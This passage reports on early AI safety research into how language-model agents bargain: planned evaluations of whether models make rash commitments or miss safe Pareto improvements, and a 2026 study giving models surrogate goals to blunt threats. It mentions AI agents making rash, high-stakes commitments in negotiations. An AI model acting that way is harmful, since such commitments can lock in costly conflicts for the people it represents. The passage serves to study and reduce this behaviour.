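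DiGiovanni's research agenda would test whether models endorse such commitments, including when a user asks for one. It would also test whether they recognise a safe Pareto improvement, reason correctly about how others would respond to it, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents.

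This work is at a very early stage. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an initial workflow, next steps after some first attempts, and a rough idea of what should count as a clear failure. (SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement.) These plans and first attempts can't establish how often models make rash commitments, or whether stronger models make fewer.

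Experiments on the remedies are also new. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, and its researchers knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements. They measured how closely a modified model's response to threats against the surrogate goal matched the original model's response to ordinary threats, and whether the change affected performance on standard tests.

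DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how well results from current models will carry over to future ones.
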